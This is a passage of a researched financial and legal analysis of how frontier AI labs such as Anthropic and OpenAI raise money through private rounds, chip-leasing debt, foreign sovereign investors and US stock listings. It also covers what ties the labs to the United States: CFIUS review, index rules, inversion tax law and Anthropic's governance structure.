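| Anthropic, May 2026 (Series H) | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia, Amazon | GIC, Temasek, MGX, Samsung and SK hynix (South Korea), Baillie Gifford (UK) |
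| OpenAI, November 2026 | $11 billion at first, up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Coatue, T. Rowe Price, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz | SoftBank, a group from the UAE |

Foreign investors probably provided not much more than 25% of OpenAI's March 2026 round, compared with about 75% of its 2025 round. SoftBank's $30 billion was about 25% of the 2026 round, and Amazon and Nvidia provided 66%. At most another 10% could have come from abroad, but that remainder included money from Microsoft and several American funds. Over the two rounds, SoftBank provided roughly 37% of OpenAI's new money.

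Anthropic (2026) named 30 investors in its May round besides the hyperscalers, but didn't say how much each one invested. At least six of them have headquarters outside the United States. The hyperscalers provided $15 billion that they had already committed, and the other investors provided the remaining $50 billion. If the six foreign investors each provided an average share of that $50 billion, they contributed about $10 billion, or 15% of the round. The true figure could easily be half as much, because all four lead investors were American, or twice as much, because sovereign funds can invest very large sums.

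These estimates classify investments by the nationality of the fund. An American venture capital firm may be investing money from a Gulf sovereign fund or a Canadian pension plan, so more of the money is foreign than the estimates show. The American firm still decides where to invest it.

OpenAI's latest round shows that American investors have limits too. OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, but it reduced the round after investors sold off AI stocks, according to Bloomberg coverage cited in *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026). It had raised $11 billion by 6 November. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) found that much of the information about such investments first appears in the investors' own filings, and private investors in OpenAI mostly don't have to file anything. The best available update is CNBC's figure of $15 billion,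 cited on 12 November in *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). A longer fall in American markets would make foreign money more attractive to both labs.

### Borrowing to pay for chips

Labs also borrow, because selling shares permanently gives up part of the company. Converge Digest reports that OpenAI had an unused bank credit line of about $4.7 billion in March 2026. The loans that pay for chips are much larger, and the lab often isn't the borrower.

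In the largest such arrangement for Anthropic, lenders fund a company created solely to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic. The company uses the rent to repay the lenders. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes roughly $36 billion of this debt, which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging for data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Broadcom has guaranteed about $29 billion of it, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The guarantee lets lenders rely on Broadcom, a large, profitable chip company, and worry less about the resale value of the chips if Anthropic stopped paying.

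Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. Under a March 2026 agreement, it will accept up to $42 billion of notes, a kind of IOU, in place of rent for other chips. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it in cash, so $10 billion of rent covered by 9% notes would grow into a debt of about $13.1 billion after three years.

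Anthropic can't use either arrangement to pay for a move. The first pays for chips that belong to someone else and sit in American buildings, and the Broadcom agreement doesn't allow any of the money to be paid in cash. Lenders finance data centres in other countries and would probably lend to a foreign project with a creditworthy tenant, but a lab that had just abandoned its American leases would not look creditworthy.

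### Venture capital in the United States, Europe and China

The United States accounted for more than half of all venture capital raised worldwide between 2012 and 2022, according to figures cited in *Essays on Finance and Entrepreneurship in a Global Venture Capital Landscape* (Weik, 2023). The gap has since widened. In 2025, American start-ups raised roughly $340 billion and European ones roughly $58 billion, though industry counts differ in which deals they include. The visible Chinese total was even smaller, but it is less informative because the Chinese state and large technology companies fund much of the country's AI work in other ways.

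The three largest rounds in the table for 2026 add up to $217 billion, nearly four times what all European start-ups raised in 2025. Total European venture capital that year was less than half of what OpenAI raised in March 2026.

Venture capital totals understate the American advantage, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia can invest tens of billions from their own profits. Amazon alone had put $18 billion into Anthropic by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), on top of its $50 billion for OpenAI. No European company sells enough computing capacity to justify investments this large.

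### Whether American investors make start-ups move

Zendesk, a software company founded in Copenhagen, looked for venture capital in 2009. Several American investors were interested, but only if its three founders moved to the United States. The founders moved, and when the company listed its shares in 2014, 72% of its employees were in the United States.

Weik, Ann-Kristin Achleitner and Reiner Braun traced the headquarters of about 11,000 start-ups in 17 European countries that first received venture capital between 2000 and 2014. About 6% moved to another country, and 86% of those went to the United States. The start-ups that moved were unusually successful. In the published version of the study, they account for 17% of the value all the start-ups created, according to CEFS, the researchers' centre in Munich.

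Of the start-ups with an American investor in their first round, 17% moved their headquarters, compared with 5% of the others. American investors might simply prefer companies that were going to move anyway, so the researchers tried several ways of separating the two explanations:

| Comparison | Increase in the chance of moving with a US investor |
| --- | --- |
| Adjusting for country, industry, year, funding, patents and other traits | 10.1 percentage points |
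| Matching each start-up with similar ones that had no US investor | 11.0 percentage points |
| Following the same start-up over time | 2.7 percentage points in the year of the investment, compared with the year before |

The three estimates don't conflict, because the first two cover the start-up's whole later life and the third covers a single year. The researchers also used the number of foreign investors already active in a start-up's area to predict whether it would get foreign money, and found a similar relationship. They don't claim to have proved that the investment causes the move, and they think the true effect is probably smaller than their estimates.

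Of 340 start-ups that moved to the United States and also received American venture capital, 145 moved before their first American investment, 98 moved in the same year, and 97 moved later. Many founders apparently found American investors only after they arrived, which is a reason for caution about treating the investment as the cause of the move.

Difficulty raising money seems to be an important motive for moving in either case. Having an American investor raised the chance of moving by 17 percentage points for start-ups with no revenue, but by only 7 for those with some. In a separate comparison, Weik found that European start-ups that moved to the United States raised much more money than those that stayed, but for many years their revenue was no higher, and they weren't more likely to list their shares. Earlier work by Conti and Guzman, which Weik discusses, found wider benefits.

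Other researchers find lower rates of relocation but a similar pattern. *New evidence on startup relocation*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), puts the rate at 3.3% to 4.3% for European start-ups with venture capital and 0.3% to 0.5% for comparable ones without it. *The new argonauts*, which uses a worldwide database, finds that only 1.4% of start-ups moved to another country. The best predictor of where they went was their early investors and those investors' connections. Companies that moved raised an average of $60 million, more than three times as much as those that stayed, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

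These studies mostly concern small companies, so their percentages don't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. They do suggest that funding draws companies towards the investor's country, which for a frontier lab means the United States. But even the high estimate implies that about nine in ten American investments in European start-ups don't lead to a move.

### Why investors ask for a Delaware company

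An American investor may want the parent company to be a Delaware corporation even if the engineers stay in Paris. American venture investors' standard contracts assume Delaware law, and judges in the state's Court of Chancery specialise in company disputes and decide them without juries. Investors can therefore predict fairly well how a court would treat a dispute over their preferred shares, which usually give them priority over founders if the company is sold.

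Americans who own shares in a foreign company can also face extra tax reporting and, in some cases, higher taxes. Early investors can lose a valuable tax exemption for gains on shares in small American companies.

A foreign start-up can satisfy these investors with a "Delaware flip". The founders create a Delaware company, exchange their existing shares for shares in it, and turn the original company into its subsidiary, without anyone having to relocate. *An empty shell* describes start-ups from central and eastern Europe that moved their headquarters abroad on paper but kept their main functions at home, though it predicts that this separation will fade as the companies grow.

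Legal reasons alone don't explain most of the moves in Weik's data, however. Start-ups with Californian investors tended to move to California, not Delaware, and companies that moved and later listed had, on average, 65% of their workers outside their country of origin by the time they listed. *Corporate relocation in venture capital finance* (2009) gives the law more weight, finding that companies moved to the United States partly because its laws were better than those in their home countries.

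Reversing a Delaware flip is harder for a company the size of a frontier lab. If the old shareholders still own at least 80% of a new foreign parent, US tax law generally treats the parent as an American company unless it does substantial business in its new country. Anthropic could become a Canadian company and still owe American corporate tax on its worldwide income. The move could also trigger tax on the gain in its shares or intellectual property, which would be a large bill for a company worth about a trillion dollars.

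### Foreign investors who could replace American ones

Abu Dhabi's MGX, which the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 set up in 2024, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that investors in the Middle East could provide $100 billion or more. He thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without this money, but he was uneasy about enriching authoritarian governments and wanted purely financial investments that gave them no influence. $100 billion would cover about 17 months of Anthropic's commitments at the rate they fall due in the year from September 2026.

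Gulf governments want data centres and advanced chips at home as well as a financial return, which in principle makes them promising partners for a lab that wants to leave the United States. But they need American export licences for the chips, and Washington has used those licences to direct their money to the United States. Under a May 2025 agreement, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. MGX is also an investor in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. It would risk its own chip supply if it paid for a lab to escape US law.

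The Qatar Investment Authority, which has roughly half a trillion dollars, joined two of Anthropic's funding rounds. In May 2025 it announced plans to invest another $500 billion in the United States over ten years, so it has little reason to help an American company move abroad.

**Singapore.** GIC, one of Singapore's state investors, led Anthropic's Series G with the American firm Coatue and helped lead the Series H. Temasek, the other state investor, has invested in both labs. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) lists the sovereign funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among the company's main backers, alongside American technology and venture firms. The Singaporean funds mainly want returns and don't appear to have asked either lab to build anything in Singapore, which has little land or spare power for large data centres.

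Singaporean investors also spread their risks. Temasek's whole portfolio was worth about 434 billion Singapore dollars in March 2025, so an investment of US$30 billion, like SoftBank's, would have taken about 9% of it. Singaporean money could replace one American investor in a funding round, but probably not all of them.

SoftBank has provided far more money than any other foreign investor. To pay for its OpenAI shares, it sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion in October 2025 and borrowed against other holdings. Its ability to fund such a purchase again depends partly on the value of its OpenAI shares, which would probably fall if OpenAI made a chaotic move abroad.

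SoftBank, a Japanese company, wants a central place in the AI industry and is building much of its AI business in the United States. It helped found Stargate, and its subsidiary will own the Ohio campus that OpenAI has leased. More than a third of OpenAI's recent funding was Japanese, and that money made OpenAI more dependent on American sites.

**European companies and governments.** ASML, a Dutch company that makes equipment for chip factories, invested €1.3 billion in the French lab Mistral in September 2025. That was the largest investment of its kind in Europe, and about 2% of Anthropic's Series H. Norway's sovereign fund has about $2 trillion, but its rules confine it largely to listed shares, bonds and property. It can invest in an unlisted company only if the company's board intends to list it.

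European governments are more likely than any other investor to want a lab to move, and they have experience of subsidising start-ups. Weik cites a count of 755 national venture capital programmes launched around the world between 2010 and 2019, which together had about as much money each year as private venture capital. But most of these programmes support many small companies. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, though it expected private investors to provide most of the money. To fund one frontier lab, European governments would have to give a foreign company more than they have so far committed to their own AI industry.

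The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent could each afford to invest billions, but their money would cause more problems than it solved for a lab that wants to keep its American customers. US officials would almost certainly oppose a large stake, and an investor under pressure from the Chinese government could demand access to the lab's technology. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused even to sell its services to companies more than half Chinese-owned.

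### What foreign investors may control

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign deals for risks to national security. It can review any transaction that would give a foreign person control of an American business, and the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell. An investor can have control without owning more than half the shares if it has the power to decide important matters, such as closing a site or appointing executives.

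Since 2020 the committee has also been able to review smaller investments in companies that handle critical technology or large amounts of sensitive personal data, which very likely includes frontier labs. It can review these investments if the investor would get a board seat, a role in important decisions or access to non-public technical information. The rules usually don't cover a fund that only buys shares and waits for them to rise.

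This helps explain why Gulf and Singaporean funds can invest in the labs with little apparent trouble. A foreign state's fund must notify the committee before acquiring at least 25% of the votes in such a company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, 25% of the shares would have cost about $241 billion, and a much smaller stake gives a fund no formal control. Even Amazon and Google will generally have no votes, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that they are projected to own more than 28% between them after the share offering.

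The committee would be less useful against a lab that reincorporated abroad but kept its American shareholders. Its rules don't treat a company as foreign if Americans ultimately own most of it, so a Canadian parent with Anthropic's current owners might not count as foreign. If foreign funds bought out the American shareholders as part of the move, the committee could stop the deal.

The US government could also approve a deal on condition that the company stays in the United States. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, it had to give the government a "golden share", which lets the president veto moving US Steel's headquarters out of Pittsburgh or its legal home out of the country. A lab that sold control to a foreign investor to become less dependent on America could end up with a similar restriction.

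### Labs that raised money elsewhere

Mistral is the best-known example of a lab that took American money without moving its headquarters from Paris. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded it there in 2023. The American firm Andreessen Horowitz led a round of about €385 million in December 2023, and another American firm, General Catalyst, led the next round. ASML then led a €1.7 billion round in 2025 that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion.

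Cohere, in Toronto, raised $500 million in August 2025 at a valuation of $6.8 billion. Two Canadian venture firms led the round, and Nvidia, AMD and Salesforce also invested. In 2026, new labs in Europe raised about $1 billion each before they had much to sell. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs in Paris, and David Silver, who had led major research projects at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Both labs attracted American and European investors.

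These cases are consistent with Weik's finding that most American investments don't lead the company to move. A strong team can raise about a billion dollars in Paris, London or Toronto, and much of it may come from California. In 2021, American investors already took part in four out of five European venture rounds above $100 million.

None of these labs has raised close to $30 billion. Mistral's 2025 round was worth about $2 billion, roughly 3% of Anthropic's Series H. Investors may have given these labs less because they were outside the United States, or because their models were less capable and their sales were smaller. The two explanations are hard to separate because more money might have improved the models.

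A lab that moved abroad from San Francisco would arrive with a proven product, and American investors might treat it much better than they treat Mistral. But investors would also have to consider that the US government could freeze the lab's money or stop its chip supply, a risk that a European founder who has never left Paris doesn't pose.

Chinese labs are stronger evidence that a developer can manage without American capital. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early work. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, raised money from Alibaba and other mainly Chinese investors, and Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, although their developers have raised a small fraction of what OpenAI and Anthropic have.

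An American lab that left the United States would find it hard to follow the example of Chinese developers. They can learn from what American labs release, which costs less than being first, and some belong to or work closely with large cloud companies. To stay at the frontier, the departing lab would still have to pay for the most expensive experiments itself.

Chinese labs also had little choice of investors. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from many investments in Chinese AI developers. The rules cover only China, Hong Kong and Macau, so an American fund could still invest in a lab that had moved to Toronto unless the US government extended the rules.

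## Listing on a US stock exchange

Private investors can supply more money in one round than any share offering has raised so far. OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026 was one and a half times the size of Anthropic's record share offering that November. But most of the money in OpenAI's round came from companies that wanted to sell chips or cloud services to OpenAI, or to build data centres with it. A listing lets a lab raise money from ordinary savers and pension funds, and lets its staff and early investors sell their shares.

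### The share offerings of 2026

SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, went public in June, raising $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, from Axios, noted that month that no company had listed on an American exchange at more than $1 trillion before.

Anthropic then broke SpaceX's record for money raised. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The offering raised $81.3 billion, about $2 billion of which went to existing shareholders. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. The banks running the sale had 30 days to buy another 147 million shares. If they bought them all, Anthropic would receive about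 $118 billion in total.

OpenAI confidentially filed its first papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 8 June. A confidential filing lets SEC staff review a draft before the public sees it. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). The latest target is the first half of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

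| Company | Date | Raised in the offering | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | June 2026 | $75 billion | $1.77 trillion |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | $81.3 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| OpenAI | First half of 2027 (expected) | Not yet known | $1.25 trillion (target for its current private round) |

Companies raise far less on other exchanges. Hong Kong was the world's busiest market for new listings in 2025, and companies listing there raised about $37 billion in total that year. New listings in London raised about £2 billion. Anthropic raised more than twice Hong Kong's annual total in one day, and roughly thirty times London's.

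These totals depend on which companies chose each exchange, so they don't measure the most that investors there could pay. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, raised $29.4 billion in Riyadh in 2019. In 2020 the Chinese payments company Ant Group was about to raise more than $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong when Chinese regulators stopped the sale. Individual investors had placed orders for many times that amount. International funds also buy shares in many countries. A frontier lab could probably raise tens of billions of dollars outside New York, but no company has yet raised $80 billion there.

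### What a listing does to a company

Before listing in the United States, a company must publish a prospectus describing its finances, contracts and risks. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's cloud contracts comes from its prospectus. After listing, an American company must keep publishing accounts and report certain events within four business days, such as signing or ending a major contract outside its ordinary business. A listed lab that agreed to merge with a foreign company would have to announce the agreement within days. US officials would then have months to respond, because shareholders and regulators usually need that long to approve a large merger.

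Shareholders can sue over what the company publishes. Someone who bought shares in the offering can claim damages for a serious false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive. For later statements, shareholders must show that the company lied or was reckless. If a lab told investors it planned to stay in California while its executives negotiated a move to Toronto, and the shares fell when the news came out, shareholders would probably sue. Moving wouldn't end the lab's liability, because in 2010 the Supreme Court limited American securities fraud law mainly to shares that trade on American exchanges or that people buy in the United States, wherever the company is based.

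Anthropic's listing also made it easier for shareholders to challenge a move abroad in court. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people it affects. Shareholders who think the directors have failed to do this can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic is worth $30 billion, so before the listing only the largest investors could have brought such a case, whereas now a moderately rich individual could. Courts usually defer to directors who have no personal interest in a decision, so the case might fail, but it could still delay the move.

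A listing also makes a company's shares more useful as payment. Staff receive part of their pay in shares, and a public market lets them sell some without waiting for the company to arrange a sale. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). The company can also buy other businesses with new shares instead of cash. At $83 a share, Anthropic could buy a $15 billion company by increasing its number of shares by about 1%. The sellers would be more likely to accept these shares because they could check the price and sell whenever the terms allowed.

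A lab that moved its legal home to another country would keep the benefits of a US listing if its shares stayed on Nasdaq, but those benefits would shrink if the move frightened investors. A researcher whose shares lost half their value after the announcement would have good reason to join a competitor that was staying in San Francisco.

### Share indexes and nationality

Index funds buy shares in every company on a published list, such as the S&P 500, without judging whether each is a good investment. They hold a large share of Americans' retirement savings, and *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) predicts that many Americans will eventually own Anthropic through them. The three largest managers of these funds together hold about a fifth of a typical company in the S&P 500. If an index provider decided that a lab was no longer American and removed it from an index, funds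 tracking that index would have to sell their shares in the lab.

The main US indexes define a company's nationality differently, and the table applies their general rules to two cases. In the first, a lab has moved only its legal home to Toronto and keeps its only listing on Nasdaq. In the second, it has also moved its headquarters and data centres.

| Index | How it treats nationality | Legal home in Toronto | Full departure |
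| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | Looks for a main listing on a US exchange, the annual report that domestic companies file, and more fixed assets and revenue in the US than in any other country | Could stay | Could lose its place |
| Russell 1000 | Compares the countries of incorporation, headquarters and main trading, and uses the location of assets or revenue if they differ | Could stay | Would probably lose its place |
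| Nasdaq-100 | Accepts foreign companies that list on Nasdaq | Could stay | Could stay |

A company's legal home may matter little to whether it can join the S&P 500. CRH, a building materials company, is Irish but does most of its business in North America. It moved its main listing from London to New York in 2023, and S&P added it to the index in December 2025. News Corporation went further to attract American funds, moving its legal home from Australia to Delaware in 2004. S&P added it that December.

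Neither lab is a typical candidate for the S&P 500 yet. S&P has long required recent profits, and Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although Oreskovic explains that most of this loss came from its accounting for convertible notes. Index membership will probably become a stronger tie once more funds own the labs. Even then, it would mainly discourage a lab from leaving the United States entirely, because a lab could change its legal home without losing its place in the index.

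### Foreign companies that list in New York

The chip designer Arm is based in Cambridge, England, but has been listed on Nasdaq since 2023. Spotify has a Luxembourg parent company and its headquarters in Stockholm, and it is listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Anthropic could likewise become a Canadian company and stay on Nasdaq. American investors can buy shares in a foreign company listed in the US as easily as in an American one, so the listing ties a lab to American investors and regulators but doesn't require it to be American.

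Research on cross-listing, in which a company listed on its home exchange also lists on a foreign one, helps to explain why New York attracts foreign companies. *Why are foreign firms listed in the U.S. worth more?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2004) compared companies at the end of 1997 using Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of its assets. Foreign companies with shares in the United States had a q 16.5% higher than other companies from the same country. For those on the major exchanges, the difference was 37%.

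They argue that investors will pay more for the shares because American rules make it harder for a controlling shareholder to take money from the others. In a later study covering 1990 to 2005, the same economists found a premium in New York every year but none on London's main market.

However, successful companies may simply be more likely to list in New York. Gozzi, Levine and Schmukler (2008) followed companies over time and found that their valuations rose before and during the year they entered international markets, then fell back. Pagano, Röell and Zechner (2002) found that the European companies that chose American exchanges were typically fast-growing, high-technology exporters. A frontier lab fits that description. But a premium based on better legal protection would be smaller for a company from Canada or Britain, where investors already have strong rights. A lab that moved to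 either country would therefore want to keep its American listing mainly because it reaches more investors.

### Foreign private issuer status

The SEC exempts many foreign companies, which it calls "foreign private issuers", from some of its rules. It doesn't require them to publish quarterly accounts or follow the American rules on shareholder votes, and it lets them use international accounting standards. The exemptions are meant to spare these companies from following two sets of rules. Congress has narrowed the exemptions a little, and since March 2026 the companies' directors and officers have had to report their dealings in the shares.

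A lab that moved to Toronto might not qualify as a foreign private issuer. A foreign company loses that status if US residents hold more than half of its voting shares and it has at least one of three other links to the United States: most of its executives or most of its directors are US citizens or residents, most of its assets are in the country, or it runs its business mainly from there. A lab that moved only its legal home would have all three links. Even if the whole lab moved, its American executives would still count as US citizens.

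Anthropic's founders might be able to avoid this. SEC guidance lets a company with several classes of shares count votes instead of shares, and the founders' single share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If they moved to Canada and held that share through a Canadian company, they could make the untested argument that US residents held less than half of the votes, even if Americans owned nearly all of the company. If the argument succeeded, Anthropic would gain only lighter reporting requirements, since the SEC could still punish it for fraud and investors could still sue it. To enter the S&P 500, Anthropic would have to keep filing the domestic annual report.

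The exemption may become harder to get. In its *Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* (2025), the SEC asked whether to change the definition of a foreign private issuer. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that the exemptions were based on the assumption that these companies would mostly trade on foreign markets and face strong regulation at home. One option is to require a minimum amount of foreign trading, a requirement that a lab listed only on Nasdaq would not meet. The SEC received more than 90 responses but had not proposed a new definition when the law firm Pryor Cashman published *Foreign Private Issuers Continue to Encounter Rocky Shores in the U.S.* in 2026.

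### The tax cost of moving a company's legal home

In an "inversion", an American company becomes a subsidiary of a foreign parent, usually by exchanging its shareholders' shares for shares in the parent. Companies once used empty companies in places like Bermuda as parents to reduce their US tax. Congress responded in 2004 with section 7874 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*.

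Whether the United States taxes the new parent as an American company depends mainly on how much of it the old shareholders own. If they keep 80% or more, it is still taxed as American. Suppose Anthropic, worth $1.5 trillion, merged with a foreign company under a new Canadian parent, and each side received shares in proportion to its value. If the partner were worth $375 billion, Anthropic's shareholders would own exactly 80% of the combined $1.875 trillion company. The partner would have to be worth more than $375 billion for the parent to count as foreign.

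| Value of the foreign partner | Anthropic shareholders' stake | Tax treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $375 billion | 80% or more | The parent pays US tax as an American company |
| More than $375 billion, up to $1 trillion | 60% to just under 80% | The parent counts as foreign, but special rules tax property moved to it for ten years |
| More than $1 trillion | Less than 60% | Section 7874 doesn't apply, but other taxes on leaving do |

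Few foreign companies are worth $375 billion, and only a handful, such as TSMC and Saudi Aramco, have been worth more than $1 trillion. If Anthropic merged with Mistral at Mistral's 2025 valuation, Anthropic's shareholders would own about 99% of the parent company.

This barrier has risen quickly as Anthropic has grown. In March 2025, when investors valued it at $61.5 billion, a partner worth just over $15 billion would have been enough. A small lab that expects to want a foreign parent therefore has reason to get one early.

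The founders' voting share creates a further problem, because the law applies the percentages "by vote or value". If the founders kept 50.1% of the votes in the new parent, Anthropic's other old shareholders would have to hold less than about 60% of the remaining votes to keep the old shareholders' total below 80%. The partner would then have to be worth about $1 trillion if every other share carried a vote, or closer to $700 billion if Amazon's and Google's shares carried none. To do the deal with a smaller partner, the founders would have to give up some control.

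Anthropic couldn't solve this by selling shares in the new parent to Canadian investors, because the law ignores shares sold in a public offering connected with the move. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Inversions* describes other rules from 2016 that block similar workarounds. A company can't avoid these rules by paying a very large dividend to shrink itself before the move. If it moves assets to a new foreign company and gives that company's shares to its own shareholders, the United States will tax the new company as American.

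Treasury can also change the rules while a company is planning its move. On 4 April 2016, it announced that it would ignore shares a foreign company had issued to buy American companies in the previous three years. Two days later, the American drug company Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger with Allergan, an Irish company that had grown through such purchases.

**The exception for real business abroad.** Section 7874 doesn't apply if the group has "substantial business activities" in the new parent's country. Under Treasury's rules, at least 25% of the group's employees, pay, assets and income must be there. The income condition is the hardest for a frontier lab to meet, because the rules assign income to the country where the customer is. A lab could hire thousands of people in Toronto, but it couldn't easily get a quarter of its sales from customers in Canada. Only a few countries have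 economies large enough to make that share realistic, and the European Union doesn't count as one country.

**The tax on intellectual property.** A foreign parent would want the lab's code, model weights and patents, and the United States taxes companies that transfer such property abroad. The ordinary rules treat the transfer as a sale in return for yearly payments that depend on what the property earns. If Anthropic's shareholders kept between 60% and 80% of the parent, section 7874 would also stop the company, for ten years, from using losses to cancel the tax on such transfers. The law taxes income from licensing the property to the parent in the same way.

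At the 21% federal rate, moving intellectual property with a taxable gain of $500 billion would eventually cost about $105 billion in tax. A lab might pay much less by leaving its current models in the American subsidiary and training the next ones abroad. Models lose value quickly, so the old ones might be worth little within a few years. But the tax authorities would probably ask what the foreign parent had paid for the staff and know-how behind the new models, because the law counts those as property too.

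American shareholders normally pay no tax when they exchange shares in a merger, but they can lose this benefit if together they end up owning more than half of a foreign parent. Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $83 a share, each founder's stake is worth about $19.9 billion. If a founder had paid almost nothing for the shares, the federal tax bill could reach $4.7 billion, and the merger would provide no cash to pay it. Congress has also put an extra tax on executives' share-based pay in some inversions.

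A lab that only wants to avoid a safety law could avoid most of these costs by remaining subject to American tax. If its shareholders kept 80% or more of a Canadian parent, US tax law would treat the parent as an American company, so the exchange generally wouldn't trigger the taxes on going abroad. The lab would need no partner and would pay roughly what it pays now, plus any Canadian tax that credits didn't offset, though it could become ineligible for some federal contracts. So section 7874 strongly discourages moving to save tax, but it does little to stop a lab from changing its legal home for other reasons.

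### Who could decide to move Anthropic

Under Delaware law, a company generally needs approval from its board and then from shareholders with a majority of the votes to merge or convert into a foreign company. At Anthropic, different people control the two approvals.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. The founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes. A move would therefore normally need the support of both the founders and directors the trust chose. Ordinary shareholders can never hold more than 49.9% of the votes, however many shares they buy, so they could neither force nor stop a move.

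Public shareholders could matter if the founders disagreed. Lichtenberg explains that if a majority of the seven founders can't agree on how to vote their share, those votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Public investors would then effectively decide, and most would probably reject a move that put the company's chips, cash and American customers at risk.

The trust seems unlikely to support leaving, though we can't tell from the trustees' backgrounds how they would vote. In late October 2026 it had four trustees and one vacancy, and three of the four had spent part of their careers close to the American government. Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank in Washington, and Christopher Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on security. The fourth, Neil Buddy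 Shah, chairs the trust and leads a global health organisation.

It is less clear whether the trust could resist the founders. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, examined the charter in force shortly before the listing and found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the trust. At the time, the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, leaving a board of six on which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the newer arrangements in the prospectus that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. Employees other than the founders now have a special class of shares with voting rights on a few matters.

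If Mowshowitz is right, the employees who would have to relocate could decide a dispute over whether Anthropic should leave the United States. Many have families and homes in California and hold much of their wealth in Anthropic shares. They might back the founders in a dispute over the company's mission, but persuading them to move to another country would be harder.

The structure will change as the founders leave. Their share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms after most of the founders have gone. Public investors would then have more votes but would need several years to replace the directors they elect, and the trust would still choose a majority of the board.

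Investors have accepted these terms partly because founder control has become common. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Anthropic goes further than most by giving a majority of board seats to people who own none of the company. Its shareholders therefore have less power to stop it from leaving the United States than they would at an ordinary company, though they could still lower the share price by selling.

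OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the board of its business. The company also has a more direct obligation to stay. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed in October 2025 not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, he announced that the company had committed to remain in California. He could try to enforce that commitment in court, even if OpenAI's shareholders wanted to leave.

### Britain's proposal for a dual listing

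In spring 2026, officials at Britain's technology department drew up a proposal for Anthropic to list in London as well as New York, as part of a wider offer. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* quotes a person familiar with the plans calling the dual listing "the dream", which suggests that the officials didn't expect to get it. Anthropic listed only on Nasdaq that November.

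Recent experience gave them reason to be doubtful. Ministers had spent more than a year trying to persuade SoftBank to list Arm at least partly in London, but SoftBank chose New York alone even though Arm is British. Anthropic had less reason to choose London. It would have had to follow a second set of disclosure rules, and most trading would probably have stayed in New York, where there would already be more buyers and sellers. The research finding no valuation premium for foreign companies on London's main market also suggests Anthropic would have gained little.

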